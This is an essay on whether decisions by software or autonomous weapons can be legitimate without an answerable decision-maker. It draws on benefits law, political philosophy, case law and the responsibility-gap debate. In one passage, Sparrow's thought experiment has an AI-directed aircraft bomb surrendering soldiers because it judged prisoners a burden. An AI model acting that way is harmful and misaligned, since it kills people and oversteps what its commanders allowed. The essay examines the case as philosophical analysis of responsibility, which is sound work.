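# Must a Decision-Maker Be Answerable to the People It Affects?

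## What does it mean for a decision-maker to be answerable?

Judges, soldiers, immigration officers and benefits offices make decisions that can take or gravely change a person's life, liberty, livelihood or standing. Many philosophers and lawyers hold that whoever makes such a decision must be able to answer for it and must grasp what it means for the person affected. Otherwise, they say, the decision is illegitimate even if it is right. They developed this argument in detail against autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human decision. Others have since applied it to benefits, courts and government generally, where software now makes or shapes decisions that officials used to make alone.

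Denise, a hypothetical claimant, has multiple sclerosis and relies on Personal Independence Payment, a British benefit that helps disabled people with the extra costs of daily living and getting about. The Department for Work and Pensions stops it. In one version, an official reads her file, decides that she no longer qualifies and sends her a letter. In the other, a program applies the same rules to the same file, reaches the same result and sends the same letter, without any official looking at the case. Denise loses the same amount of money either way. The dispute is over whether the program's decision is wrong in some way that the official's is not.

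The second version is legally plausible. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows an officer or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" to make a decision that belongs to the Secretary of State. An amendment that took effect in 2013 brought Personal Independence Payment under the section. An article in *Counsel*, a magazine for barristers, quotes a minister's statement of March 2025 that the department had deployed 58 automations, 38 of which were still active. The tools the article describes mostly score or flag claims for staff to review, rather than cutting off someone like Denise on their own.

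### Legitimate, correct, lawful, accepted

Legitimacy is the quality that makes a decision rightfully made and binding on the people subject to it. A decision can be correct without being legitimate. The Legal Theory Lexicon's *Legitimacy* (2005), an introduction for law students, gives the example of a court that settles a lawsuit by tossing a coin. Even if the coin favours the party who would have won a fair trial, the decision is illegitimate. A legitimate decision can also be wrong. If an honest court makes a mistake, its verdict still binds the loser until a higher court overturns it.

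Philosophers disagree about how far the two can come apart, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains. For John Rawls, legitimate institutions may be unjust, but just institutions are always legitimate. Philip Pettit allows a gap in both directions, so that a state which imposes a just order in an inappropriate way is illegitimate. Anyone who objects to the program in Denise's case while granting that it got the answer right needs a gap like Pettit's. (Rawls was writing about whole institutions, so a follower of his could still call a single correct decision illegitimate.)

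On what the Legal Theory Lexicon calls a reliability theory, the coin toss is illegitimate because it doesn't pick the right winner often enough. If legitimacy requires only that a procedure be right often enough, a program that makes fewer mistakes than the department's officials is at least as legitimate as they are, whether or not anybody answers for it. Defenders of the answerable decision-maker therefore have to hold that legitimacy requires something more, such as respect for the person whose money it is.

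Legality is a separate matter again. When President Truman ordered the seizure of American steel mills during the Korean War, nobody doubted that he had won the 1948 election, but people did doubt that he had the legal power to seize the mills. A critic could call the seizure illegitimate on that ground alone. Unlawfulness can therefore count against legitimacy, but lawfulness does not seem to be enough for it. If it were, Parliament would have settled Denise's case by amending the 1998 Act, and people who object to automated benefit decisions do not usually think an amendment could settle it. In *Legitimacy and the Constitution* (2005), the legal scholar Richard Fallon distinguishes legal, sociological and moral legitimacy, and the argument about answerability is about the moral kind.

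Sociological legitimacy is a matter of what people believe. Max Weber held that a regime is legitimate when the people living under it have a certain faith in it. Surveys and experiments can measure that faith, and "perceived legitimacy" is a safer name for it, because people can accept an authority because of false beliefs about it. But the political theorist David Beetham, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, thinks that power is legitimate when one can justify it in terms of its subjects' own beliefs. On that view, what Denise and her neighbours think is part of the moral question too. Still, a poll in which most people said they were happy with the program would not by itself show that the program had any right to decide.

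### What accountability consists of

People use "accountability" for almost anything they like about a government. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the European Union, complains that the word resembles "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and offers a narrow definition in its place. Accountability, for Bovens, is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor might be an official or a whole agency. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body, a superior or a journalist. The relationship has three stages:

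1. The actor must inform the forum about its conduct, and explain and justify that conduct, particularly when something has gone wrong.
2. The forum can question the actor, either about the information or about whether the conduct was legitimate.
3. The forum can pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Some scholars think that explaining and debating are enough without the last stage, but Bovens argues that the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely handing over information. The consequences need not follow, and they need not be punishments. Ombudsmen in many countries, for example, cannot formally punish anybody but are still good at getting people redress.

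Andrew Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds the same structure in clause 61 of Magna Carta, where twenty-five barons are the forum. If the king or his officials offend against anyone, four of the barons may go to the king, declare the offence and claim redress, backed by all twenty-five and their soldiers.

The definition leaves out transparency and control, which matter for software and which people often offer in place of accountability. If the department published all of the program's code, Denise could read it but would still have nobody to question. Control means power over someone or something, and Bovens treats accountability as one form of it among many. An engineer who can rewrite the program controls it, but neither explains anything to the other.

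Accountability is also different from causation, blame and legal liability. Under the British convention of ministerial responsibility, a minister answers to Parliament for things that junior officials did and that the minister may never have heard of. In the frauds at Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, a statistician who only processed data helped cause the outcome but deserved little blame. Forums often approve of what they hear, and sometimes reward it, so an actor can be fully accountable and blameless. Most European countries exempt public bodies from criminal liability, but those bodies still answer to auditors, parliaments and administrative courts.

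In one respect, Bovens's definition requires less than the argument about legitimacy does, because his forum need not include the person the decision is about. An agency could satisfy its auditors every year without answering Denise's letters. Bovens does discuss accountability to clients and citizens, but he doubts that the panels and public reports set up for this purpose amount to real accountability, because clients and citizens often have no power to judge the agency or impose anything on it. The argument about legitimacy requires an answer to the people affected, so at the least Denise must be able to start the process herself, and somebody must be obliged to respond.

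Some scholars use "answerability" only for the first stage, the duty to give reasons, as *An Interactionist View of Accountability* does. In the argument below, it covers all three stages.

### The argument in premises

1. A serious decision is legitimate only if the people it affects can demand an answer for it. This is the answerability condition.
2. A serious decision is legitimate only if the decider grasps what it means for the person affected. This is the understanding condition.
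3. A computer program cannot answer for a decision.
4. A computer program cannot grasp what a decision means for anybody.
5. So a serious decision made by a computer program is not legitimate.

Premises 1 and 3 are meant to yield the conclusion on their own, as are premises 2 and 4, so a critic who wants to defend the program has to rebut both pairs. A decision-maker can be answerable without understanding the people it affects, like a judge who must give reasons and face appeals but sees defendants only as case numbers. A kindly autocrat who knows every subject's troubles and cannot be removed has the understanding but is not answerable. Both conditions apply to people as well as machines, so if premise 1 is true, the autocrat's decisions are illegitimate for the same reason as the program's.

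Most people who know the argument know it in a much shorter form, from a photograph of a typed page usually dated 1979 and attributed to IBM. The page reads "A computer can never be held accountable", and concludes that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. Its origin is uncertain. *Denial of Judgment and Responsibility* (2023), a blog post by Book and Sword, traces the image to a Twitter user called @bumblebike, who posted it on 17 February 2017. In *A computer can never be held accountable*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) also dates its first appearance to that month, and links to a post in which the same user says that it came from internal IBM training in 1979. Jonty Wareing, who wrote to IBM about the page, says that somebody found it among their father's work papers. A flood destroyed the original in 2019. An IBM archivist searched several times and found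 nothing, which proves little, since branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archive.

In the photograph, contributors to Metabunk, a forum for checking doubtful claims, made out text showing through from another sheet. It concerns "the computer mandate", and under accountability it reads "none whatsoever". One contributor thinks this makes a genuine training handout more likely than an elaborate hoax, and that seems right. IBM's own website now carries the line too, in Doug Bonderud's article *AI decision-making*, which credits it to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979". But the article dates from January 2025, almost eight years after the picture began circulating, so it more likely repeats the attribution than confirms it. The page is probably a real IBM handout, but the year rests on one person's word, "manual" is a guess, and there is no sign that the sentence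 was ever company policy.

The page's conclusion, that a computer must not make decisions because it cannot be held accountable, follows only if the decision-maker itself has to be the one who answers. A contributor to Metabunk objected that whoever delegated authority to the computer is certainly accountable. Andy Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, disputes the premise that a computer cannot be held accountable. He says nobody can shame a computer, but engineers can monitor it constantly and reprogram it at the first sign of trouble, which no employer could do to an employee. In Bovens's terms, this is control, not accountability. It might well lead to fewer wrong decisions, but it would not get Denise an explanation.

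### Does the decider itself have to answer?

The longer argument has the same gap as the IBM page. Its two conditions can be read strictly, so that the decider itself must meet them, or institutionally, so that it is enough for some person or body with authority over the decision to meet them. The conclusion follows from Premise 3 only on the strict reading. On the institutional reading, a program's inability to answer for a decision doesn't matter if such a person or body can.

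Both readings have examples in ordinary government. Bovens describes a disciplinary tribunal that establishes how far each doctor's own work met professional standards. He considers this individual kind of accountability the most morally adequate, because people answer for what they did, not for their rank. He also describes a corporate kind, where the organisation answers as a body, and a hierarchical kind, where the person at the top answers for everyone below. Large bureaucracies relied on these last two long before they had computers. Anyone who applies the strict reading consistently will therefore condemn much of human government too, since the official who drafted a letter seldom appears to defend it.

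The institutional reading has its own difficulty, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. So many people handle a decision that outsiders can't tell who contributed what. One of the people Bonderud quotes says that shared accountability often leads to none. The institutional reading therefore needs a minimum standard, or any agency with a complaints address would satisfy it. In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Kai Yao (2026) suggests a standard under which whoever hands work over must leave somebody able to say what the work was, defend relying on the result, and show people how to challenge or change the arrangement.

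Answering for a decision is easier to hand over than understanding its effects. A minister can explain next month a decision that a clerk made today. But if it matters that somebody understood what losing the money would do to Denise, it presumably matters that they understood it when the decision was made. Someone who first learns of her from the appeal papers can understand this only afterwards.

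### The two versions of Denise's case

On the strict reading of answerability, the program's decision is illegitimate if premise 3 is true. The official's decision is legitimate only if that official can be made to explain it, take questions and face consequences. If the letter arrives unsigned and a colleague who never saw the file defends the decision, then the official's decision is illegitimate too.

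Both decisions can pass or fail on the institutional reading. The 1998 Act is institutional in spirit because it makes an officer responsible for the computer. But that officer may not know why the computer stopped Denise's payment. Counsel points out that claimants are entitled to a written explanation of any decision they can appeal, and suggests that full automation with little human oversight might breach the section itself. Yao imagines an applicant who receives a clear and formally correct decision from a public agency but cannot reach anyone able to explain why the rule is as it is. That decision fails on either reading, even if a human made it.

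The understanding condition divides the cases differently. On a strict reading, it rules out the program if premise 4 is true, along with an official who rushes through files without taking in what they describe. On an institutional reading, the result depends on whose understanding counts. The civil servants who wrote the rules presumably knew what the benefit was for and what people would lose without it, though they had never heard of Denise. People who accept the condition disagree about whether that general knowledge is enough.

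Something like the second version has happened in Australia, under a scheme that makes welfare payments conditional on tasks such as looking for work and that also covers disability employment services. From April 2022 the law required officers to use discretion, considering individual circumstances, before they reduced or cancelled anyone's income support. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, as *Information Age* reported, found that the system went on cancelling payments as soon as an officer recorded a failure to comply. Kat Wong and Mitchell report in *Shadows of robodebt as welfare unlawfully cancelled* that 964 people had been cut off automatically by July 2024. On the strict reading, the mistake was letting a system cancel anyone's payment at all, while on the institutional reading it was cancelling payments without the case-by-case judgement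 that Parliament had required from officers.

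## Why might legitimacy require an answerable decision-maker?

Many people would think Denise loses nothing in the second version of her case, as long as the program does the work as well as the official. Anyone who accepts the answerability condition has to say what she would lose. Philosophers have given at least four accounts of this loss, and there is also a more practical argument that people who have to answer for their mistakes may make fewer of them. Most of these arguments support only the institutional reading of the condition. The exception is Stephen Darwall's account, which partly supports the strict reading.

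### Power that nobody can contest

Philip Pettit starts from Roman slavery. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he explains that in Roman thought a slave had no freedom at all, however much latitude the master allowed. A slave with an easygoing master could spend the day as he pleased only because the master had not chosen to stop him. Pettit calls this condition domination and understands freedom as its absence. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), he writes that a free person is not subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other".

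States constantly interfere with people, so Pettit needs to explain how a state could do this without dominating them. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that interference does not dominate people who can control it, and that much of this control lies in the power to contest particular decisions. Suppose an official can stop Denise's payment and she has no way to challenge it. She then depends on the official's goodwill much as the slave depends on the master's, even if the official is conscientious and never makes a mistake. If nobody can rightfully hold that sort of power, the decision is legitimate only if Denise can take it to someone who can reverse it.

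The argument depends heavily on what the official *could* do. Enough of Denise's neighbours, acting together, could rob her, and the law protects her only while enough other people keep supporting it. If the mere possibility of unchecked interference makes a person unfree, nobody has ever been free and no tribunal could help. If the interference also has to be likely, then a good master's character affects whether the person under him is free, and the case Pettit began with no longer supports his view. Niko Kolodny has challenged republicans' use of non-domination to work out what the state ought to do, and Pettit addresses this challenge in the 2026 paper.

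A program that applies fixed rules does not seem to have a will that Denise could be subject to, so in that respect she might be better off with it than with an official who bends the rules for people he likes. But somebody in the department chose the rules and can change them, and she is subject to that person's will in both versions of her case. A tribunal that can order the department to pay protects her equally well in both, whether or not it can question whoever made the first decision. Pettit's argument therefore supports only the institutional reading, though a demanding form of it, since a complaints line whose staff can only apologise would not reduce the department's power.

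The German political philosopher Rainer Forst also writes about domination, but explains it through what he calls a right to justification. He argues that nobody may subject people to a legal, political or social order that cannot be properly justified to them as free and equal members. A proper justification must be reciprocal, meaning that its defenders claim nothing for themselves that they deny to others, and general, meaning that they ignore nobody's objections. If Denise has this right, then refusing to give her any reason for a decision about her denies her standing as an equal, even if the decision is correct.

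Forst wants the justification to hold both "factually in appropriate procedures" and counterfactually, in our best judgement of what people could accept. The counterfactual half would not yield the answerability condition by itself, because a philosopher could prove that Denise has no reasonable objection to the benefit rules without anyone speaking to her. So the argument rests on the demand for actual procedures, and there are two ways to defend that demand. One is that powerful people are bad at guessing what others could accept, so answerability helps to avoid error. The other is that giving people a hearing is part of treating them as equals, but that is close to what the critic denies. Forst's argument, too, is institutional, because it concerns whole orders. If parliament debated the benefit rules every year and the courts were open to anyone who objected, the order might pass his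 test even if no one ever explained Denise's letter to her.

### Claims that people make on one another

Suppose a man is standing on Denise's foot. Stephen Darwall's *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (2007) uses a similar example to distinguish two ways she could get him to move. She could make him see that she is in pain, so that he wants the pain to stop. A whimper might be enough, and his reason for moving would apply to anyone who could relieve her. Or she could demand that he get off because it is her foot. Darwall calls the reason this demand gives him second-personal. It exists only if she has the authority to make the demand, and the man cannot accept it without accepting that he is answerable to her if he refuses.

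Darwall then describes someone who never steps on anyone's foot and treats this as an absolutely binding rule, but who denies that anyone has the authority to demand it. He does no harm, but on Darwall's view he does not respect other people as persons, because he recognises no authority in them. A benefits program that always paid the right amount but that nobody answered for would leave Denise in much the same position as this man's neighbours, because she would get the money but could not insist on it. This is probably the clearest explanation of what a correct decision could lack.

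Darwall can also use it to reply to anyone who defends the program by its results. He would say that results are the wrong kind of reason, because they might show that it is desirable for somebody to have power over Denise, but not that this person has the authority. Consequences can still count, but only as part of an argument about what people may demand of one another.

The argument extends to the state because legal decisions purport to bind people as well as force them to comply. Darwall's example is a sergeant who orders a private to do ten push-ups. She assumes that the private can see for himself that he ought to obey, and that he would be to blame if he did not. Without that assumption she would only be threatening him. Darwall concludes that authority is rightful only if its holders could justify it to the people under it, consistently with everyone's equal standing to make claims.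 In *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, a commentary on Darwall's book, Christine Korsgaard describes this in terms of the conditions a demand must meet to give someone a reason. When the department's letter does not meet them, it still changes Denise's income, but she has no duty to accept it.

A sceptic could object that this argument concerns what people must assume when they make demands, that those assumptions can be false, and that the department could simply stop the money without demanding anything. The objection has some force against Darwall's theory of morality in general. It has less force here, because a department that gave up any claim to bind Denise would also give up its claim that the decision was legitimate.

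Darwall comes closest to the strict reading in his account of what a responsible agent must be able to do. He argues that we can hold someone responsible only if we suppose that they can hold themselves responsible, by recognising a valid complaint and acting on it. If a program cannot do this, nobody can hold it responsible, which is premise 3 of the argument. If a binding decision is also a demand that the decider makes of Denise, then the decider itself must be able to answer her.

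The second step is the doubtful one, because the letter comes from the department, whoever or whatever drafted it. Darwall himself allows claims to pass through intermediaries. Under the rule of law, the victim of a wrong must seek compensation through the courts, and the courts punish criminals in the name of the whole moral community. If others can press Denise's claim for her, it is hard to see why others cannot answer it for the decider. A defender of the strict reading needs an extra premise, that for some decisions the person affected must be able to directly address whoever weighs their case. Many people would find this easier to believe about a decision to kill someone than about a decision to stop a payment.

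### Officials as the public's agents

Jeremy Waldron (2014), in *Accountability*, compares officials with an estate agent. The client's money is at stake and the agent acts in her name, so she can ask at any time what he has been doing, even if she trusts him completely and has no thought of sacking him. In a democracy, Waldron argues, officials conduct the people's business on their behalf, and so owe them an account of "even their wisest and most impeccable behaviour".

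He calls this agent-accountability and contrasts it with forensic accountability, in which a court or similar body judges someone's conduct by an existing standard. Denise can use both. When she appeals, the tribunal holds officials to the statute, which is forensic accountability. When she asks her MP why the benefit rules treat multiple sclerosis as they do, she chooses the standard herself, and she can complain that the rule is cruel as well as that someone misapplied it. Like Bovens, Waldron holds that the people must be able to act on what they hear, but he doesn't think the duty to explain depends on anyone considering a sanction.

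The comparison makes the duty quite demanding. An estate agent may not tell a client to find out for herself what he has done, and he must explain it, as far as possible, in a form she can understand. Waldron therefore treats the public's ignorance of what officials do as the officials' failure. He calls an official's refusal to give an account "simple insolence". He is equally critical of agencies that hand out feedback cards and call it accountability, since the agency alone decides what to do with the cards. And because officials owe the account to people individually as well as collectively, they cannot tell Denise that they answer only to the nation as a whole.

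An official can use independent judgement and still be answerable. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a member of Parliament should not take instructions from them. He still sent them a long account of his conduct over America in 1777, and he accepted the result when he lost their support and his seat in 1780.

Waldron's argument depends on the premise that officials are agents of the people. In the Venetian republic, as Waldron describes it, nobles accepted that government was public business and the senate scrutinised officials, but ordinary Venetians had no right to demand an account from anybody. The officials were more like trustees. Someone who thinks modern officials are also trustees, with a duty to serve the public and obey the law, can reject Waldron's premise without approving of tyranny. Waldron also lists American federal judges among the officials who are not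 agent-accountable at all. Few people think their judgments are illegitimate for that reason, so if judges meet the answerability condition, they must do so in another way, through published reasons and appeals.

The agency model also has trouble with people who are not principals, such as a foreigner facing deportation or a tenant whose landlord is a private company. It has trouble with voters too. *What Will You Tell Them When They Ask You?* (*Political Theory*, 2026) discusses the formal unaccountability of ordinary citizens, which goes back to classical Athens. Waldron's model can explain why voters do not answer to officials, who work for them. But voters' choices can gravely affect other people's lives, and the model gives those people no one to question.

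Of the two readings, Waldron clearly favors the one in which the institution must be answerable. A civil servant answers to a minister, the minister to Parliament, and its members to their voters, and Waldron counts the whole chain as accountability. An estate agent who priced a house with software would still owe the client an explanation of the price. By the same reasoning, a department that cannot find out why its program stopped Denise's payment has failed in its duty, even if the minister is willing to take the blame.

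### Catching errors and deterring abuse

The practical argument is that answerability can improve decisions, and it needs no theory of persons or of democracy. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), by the American political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, explains that accountability operates after the event, when others examine what someone did and can punish it, whereas a veto blocks an action in advance. People who expect this scrutiny may behave better. Someone like Denise also knows things that the file leaves out. The symptoms of multiple sclerosis often come and go, and the assessor may have met her on a good day. If nobody has to listen to her, the department won't learn this.

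The strength of this practical argument depends on the facts. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* points out that the people who check decisions need time and expertise, and that voters, who have the power to punish, may know very little. Officials who fear criticism may also refuse every doubtful claim to be safe. The argument will not persuade anyone who holds a reliability theory of legitimacy, because it treats answerability only as a means to better decisions, and another means might work better. For example, the constant monitoring that Masley describes might reduce errors more than an appeal system would.

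The argument does not support the strict reading either. A program does not fear punishment, so threatening it will not improve it, but the threat may well improve the conduct of the managers who bought the program and the staff who maintain it.

### The one who decides must hear

Lawyers had rules of this kind long before these philosophers wrote. The oldest is the right to be heard. In 1723 an English court ordered the University of Cambridge to restore Richard Bentley's degrees, because the university had taken them away without hearing him. One judge remarked that even God had called on Adam to defend himself before sentencing him. God presumably knew what Adam had done, so the remark suggests that a hearing has some purpose besides establishing the facts. In *Cooper v. Wandsworth Board of Works* (1863), a local board had demolished a half-built house because the builder had not given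 the notice that an Act required. The Act did not mention a hearing, but the judges held that the board should have heard the builder first.

The US Supreme Court has applied the right to cases much like Denise's, though not always for the same purpose. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Court held that officials must give people on welfare a hearing before cutting them off, and that whoever decides should state the reasons and the evidence. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it held that for disability benefits a hearing after the payments stopped was enough. The Court weighed what the claimant stood to lose, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards against the cost to the government. This reasoning follows the practical argument, and it allows the state to give people less of a hearing where a hearing would correct few mistakes.

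The duty to give reasons is less uniform. English common law imposes no general duty on public authorities to give reasons, but many statutes require them, and judges have required them where fairness seemed to call for it. In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary must explain why he was keeping a life prisoner in jail for longer than the judges had recommended. The duty supports the right to be heard, since a person who doesn't know why she lost can't tell whether to appeal or what to argue. It is harder to fulfil when an authority uses software to make decisions.

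The rule closest to the strict reading comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936). The Secretary of Agriculture had fixed the maximum rates that commission firms could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards, under an Act that required a full hearing. In fifty consolidated suits, the firms alleged that the Secretary had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence or the arguments, and had relied on what his staff told him. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear". Examiners could take the evidence and subordinates could sift it, but the officer who made the decision had to consider the evidence himself.

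In a sequel, *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the order because the firms had not had the full hearing that the Act required. They had never had a proper chance to learn the government's claims and reply to them. When the dispute returned in 1941, the Court said that the firms' lawyers should never have questioned the Secretary about how he reached his conclusions. American law thus requires the decision-maker to have considered the case, but gives the people affected very little means of checking whether this happened.

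*Morgan* is about listening before a decision, not answering for it afterwards. On answering for decisions, British judges had already taken the institutional view in *Local Government Board v. Arlidge* (1915). A man had appealed to a government department against an order closing his house as unfit to live in. He complained that he did not know which official had rejected his appeal and had never been able to address that person. The House of Lords ruled against him, partly because the minister was responsible to Parliament for whatever the department did.

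### To whom do decision-makers owe an answer?

Assuming Denise has a vote, she is entitled to an answer both because the department acts on her behalf as a citizen and because it has stopped her money. Grant and Keohane describe two models of accountability that differ when only one of these reasons applies. Under the delegation model, power-holders answer to whoever entrusted them with power, while under the participation model they answer to the people their actions affect.

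Grant and Keohane's main example is the World Bank, which states created and fund. The Bank considers itself thoroughly accountable because its officers answer to their superiors and ultimately to those states. Grant and Keohane cite Joseph Stiglitz, its former chief economist, who had to resign after antagonising the US government, and they say this is as it should be under the delegation model. Campaigning organisations call the Bank unaccountable because it does not answer to the poor people affected by its policies. Both sides can be right, each under its own model of accountability. People seldom notice the difference between the models in a democracy, because voters both give the government its power and live under it.

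Waldron's argument rests on delegation. Pettit, Forst and Darwall instead give the claim to an answer to the person subject to the power, whoever conferred it, and the answerability condition does the same. This fits the cases of the deportee and the villager whose land a Bank-funded dam has flooded, but the condition needs some limit on who counts as affected. Grant and Keohane point out that OPEC's decisions affect anyone who buys petrol, yet nobody thinks this entitles motorists to attend its meetings.

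Robert Goodin, another political theorist, is willing to do without the limit. He starts from the principle that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a vote on it. In this simple form, the principle is circular, because nobody can say whom a decision affects until it has been made, and the outcome depends on who took part. So Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, extends the vote to everyone whom any possible decision, on any possible agenda, would probably affect. That includes almost everyone in the world on almost every question, and he accepts that the ideal would be a single global democracy in which everybody votes on everything. He adds that including people with no stake does no harm, because if people vote their interests, those without a stake will vote at random and their votes will cancel out.

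The main objection is that this has absurd implications. According to *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024), Robert Dahl, who gave the principle its best-known modern form, thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he soon listed its troubling results. For example, people who pay more tax might deserve more votes, and a Latin American friend of his had suggested, half seriously, that his own people should vote in American elections. In Denise's case, the principle would give millions of strangers a vote on her benefit, which is worse than letting an official decide.

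One alternative is to include only people subject to a government's laws. But Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) argue in *Enfranchising all subjected* that even the best version of this has serious difficulties and that the all-affected principle must supplement it. The villager with the flooded land may not be subject to any law the Bank has made.

The answerability condition can avoid most of the trouble because it does not give people votes. As Fung and Gray note, people can have influence in weaker ways, for instance when the law obliges a decision-maker to review the effects on them. Explaining a decision to someone is much less demanding than sharing it with them, and the condition applies only to serious decisions about a person. Denise's landlord may get his rent late, but the decision was not about him. The line is still hard to draw for a central bank, whose interest rates can put thousands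 of people out of work even though it never made a decision about any one of them.

Some people cannot ask for an answer at all. For young children, the infirm and future generations, Goodin proposes a guardian who knows their interests and cares enough to press them, usually someone close to them. Similarly, under British benefits law, if Denise became too ill to manage her claim, the department could appoint a relative or friend to act for her, and that person could then challenge the decision.

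## Can anyone answer for a death caused by an autonomous weapon?

Armies accept rules about whom they may kill, and they sometimes put soldiers on trial for breaking them. They do this even though nobody gives an enemy soldier a hearing before firing at him, the dead cannot ask for an answer, and the people who might ask on their behalf usually belong to the other side. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly be held responsible for deaths caused by a weapon that chose its own targets, and that armies should therefore not use such a weapon.

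### Why somebody must be responsible

Sparrow's premise is that an army can fight justly only if others can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes. He treats this as part of *jus in bello*, the rules of just war theory on how armies may fight, as distinct from when they may go to war. He means moral and legal responsibility, which takes more than causing a death, since even a faulty fuse can do that.

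His main reason is respect for the enemy. If an army kills people without anyone accepting responsibility for the decision, or even being open to blame for it, Sparrow thinks it treats them like vermin. He adds that the relatives of the dead have a right to know why they died, which includes knowing who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. This is the answerability condition with the relatives standing in for the person affected. (Some people think that death by machine offends the victim's dignity whoever is responsible, but Sparrow's argument here does not depend on that.)

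Other reasons are more practical. Soldiers must distinguish legitimate targets from everyone else, and it is hard to apply that rule to an attack if nobody can say whose attack it was. Courts also could not prosecute war criminals they could not identify, and armies would probably behave worse as a result.

Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which no one is to blame, and he regards them as regrettable failures to live up to the principle. He objects to a weapon only if its nature makes it typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the people it kills. In his view, anti-personnel mines fail this test because a mine kills whoever steps on it, and nobody decided that it should be that person. So even a device with no intelligence can violate the condition.

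### The surrendering soldiers

To test the premise, Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI system, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made it clear that they want to surrender. The system acts for reasons, though bad ones, and not because of a targeting error or confused orders. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers who saw it. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom prosecutors should charge when an AI system does it.

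The programmers would deserve to be charged if they had been negligent. But if they warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle anyway has taken on the risk. More importantly, Sparrow argues that a system which learns from experience will come to make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them for these choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

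The armed forces would prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders a barrage accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks the comparison works for existing weapons, but not for one that really picks its own targets. The more the weapon chooses for itself, the less the officer's orders determine whom it kills, and at some point the officer would be punished for a choice he or she did not make.

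That leaves the machine, which Sparrow rules out because nobody could punish it in a way that would mean anything.

An army could still announce that the commander is responsible, and Sparrow admits that this seems to be the only possible solution. He concludes that using such weapons would be unfair either to the people they might kill or to the officer who takes the blame. His premise sounds institutional, since he asks only that *someone* be responsible. But he also holds that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else is responsible for what it does. Together, these claims imply that only whoever chose to drop the bombs could fairly answer for it, which is close to the strict reading.

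Sparrow agrees that requiring a human to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he doubts that this solution would last. Air combat is becoming too fast for people to follow, enemies will try to cut the links between weapons and their operators, and a country whose weapons need human approval will be at a disadvantage against one whose weapons do not. He sees the same problem when software sorts radar signals into friends and foes and a pilot fires at an icon. If the software misidentified the target, it is unclear how much the pilot is to blame.

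### Child soldiers

Sparrow's problem is usually called the responsibility gap, which arises when a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004, and Lauwaert (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility*, credits him as the first to apply it to technology. For Matthias, a gap can open whenever designers build a system to adapt to its surroundings, because nobody can then fully predict what it will do. Sparrow's version is narrower because it requires a system that acts for its own reasons. A spam filter that learns from its mistakes might create a gap on Matthias's account but not on Sparrow's.

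Sparrow's best illustration compares autonomous weapons to an army of children. Sending children to fight is wrong partly because they make decisions about life and death without being fully responsible for them. They don't understand the morality of what they do well enough to deserve punishment, but they are too independent for their commanders to control them. This is a problem even when the children are reliable, since a child assassin might be a surer way of killing a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height. Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons could easily reach the same position between tool and moral agent, and he finds it hard to imagine them getting beyond it.

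Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the same example against him. They accept that some deaths do fall into such a gap. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in England abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen the killing, nobody was fully responsible. But Simpson and Müller hold Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, responsible for the people those children killed, along with the adult lieutenants who helped him. Anyone who hands a dangerous tool to someone not yet competent to use it is negligent and therefore responsible for what happens. In the same way, a person who hands a learner driver the car keys and stays at home is not excused by the learner's half-competence.

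I think this defeats Sparrow's use of the comparison, because a commander does not escape blame just because the killer made choices. But it does not settle the case of the bombed column. Arming a child is wrong before anybody dies, so an adult can always be blamed for that earlier wrong. An officer who sends out a thoroughly tested weapon may have done nothing wrong by then, unless using such weapons is already negligent, which is what the two sides disagree about.

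### An accepted rate of error

Simpson and Müller base a separate account of careful deployment on engineering. A bridge has to withstand certain loads, temperatures and earthquakes, but only to a required degree of reliability, which they call the tolerance level. That level depends on what safety costs and who bears the risk. If a driver takes a seven-ton truck over a bridge with a five-ton limit, the driver is responsible for the collapse. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge falls in a flood expected once in three hundred years, it may be nobody's fault, because the money needed to prevent the collapse would have done more good elsewhere.

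Simpson and Müller divide responsibility for weapons in the same way. Public authorities must set the tolerance level, test the weapons and license them. Engineers must build to the standard, and commanders must keep to the conditions of use. Each is to blame for deaths caused by their own failures, and a government that did not regulate at all would be to blame for deaths that regulation should have prevented. But suppose the standard allows a weapon to attack one civilian for every hundred combatants, and everybody does their job. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody is to blame for the deaths that remain, provided that the weapons put civilians at less risk than human soldiers would, and at as little risk as the technology allows.

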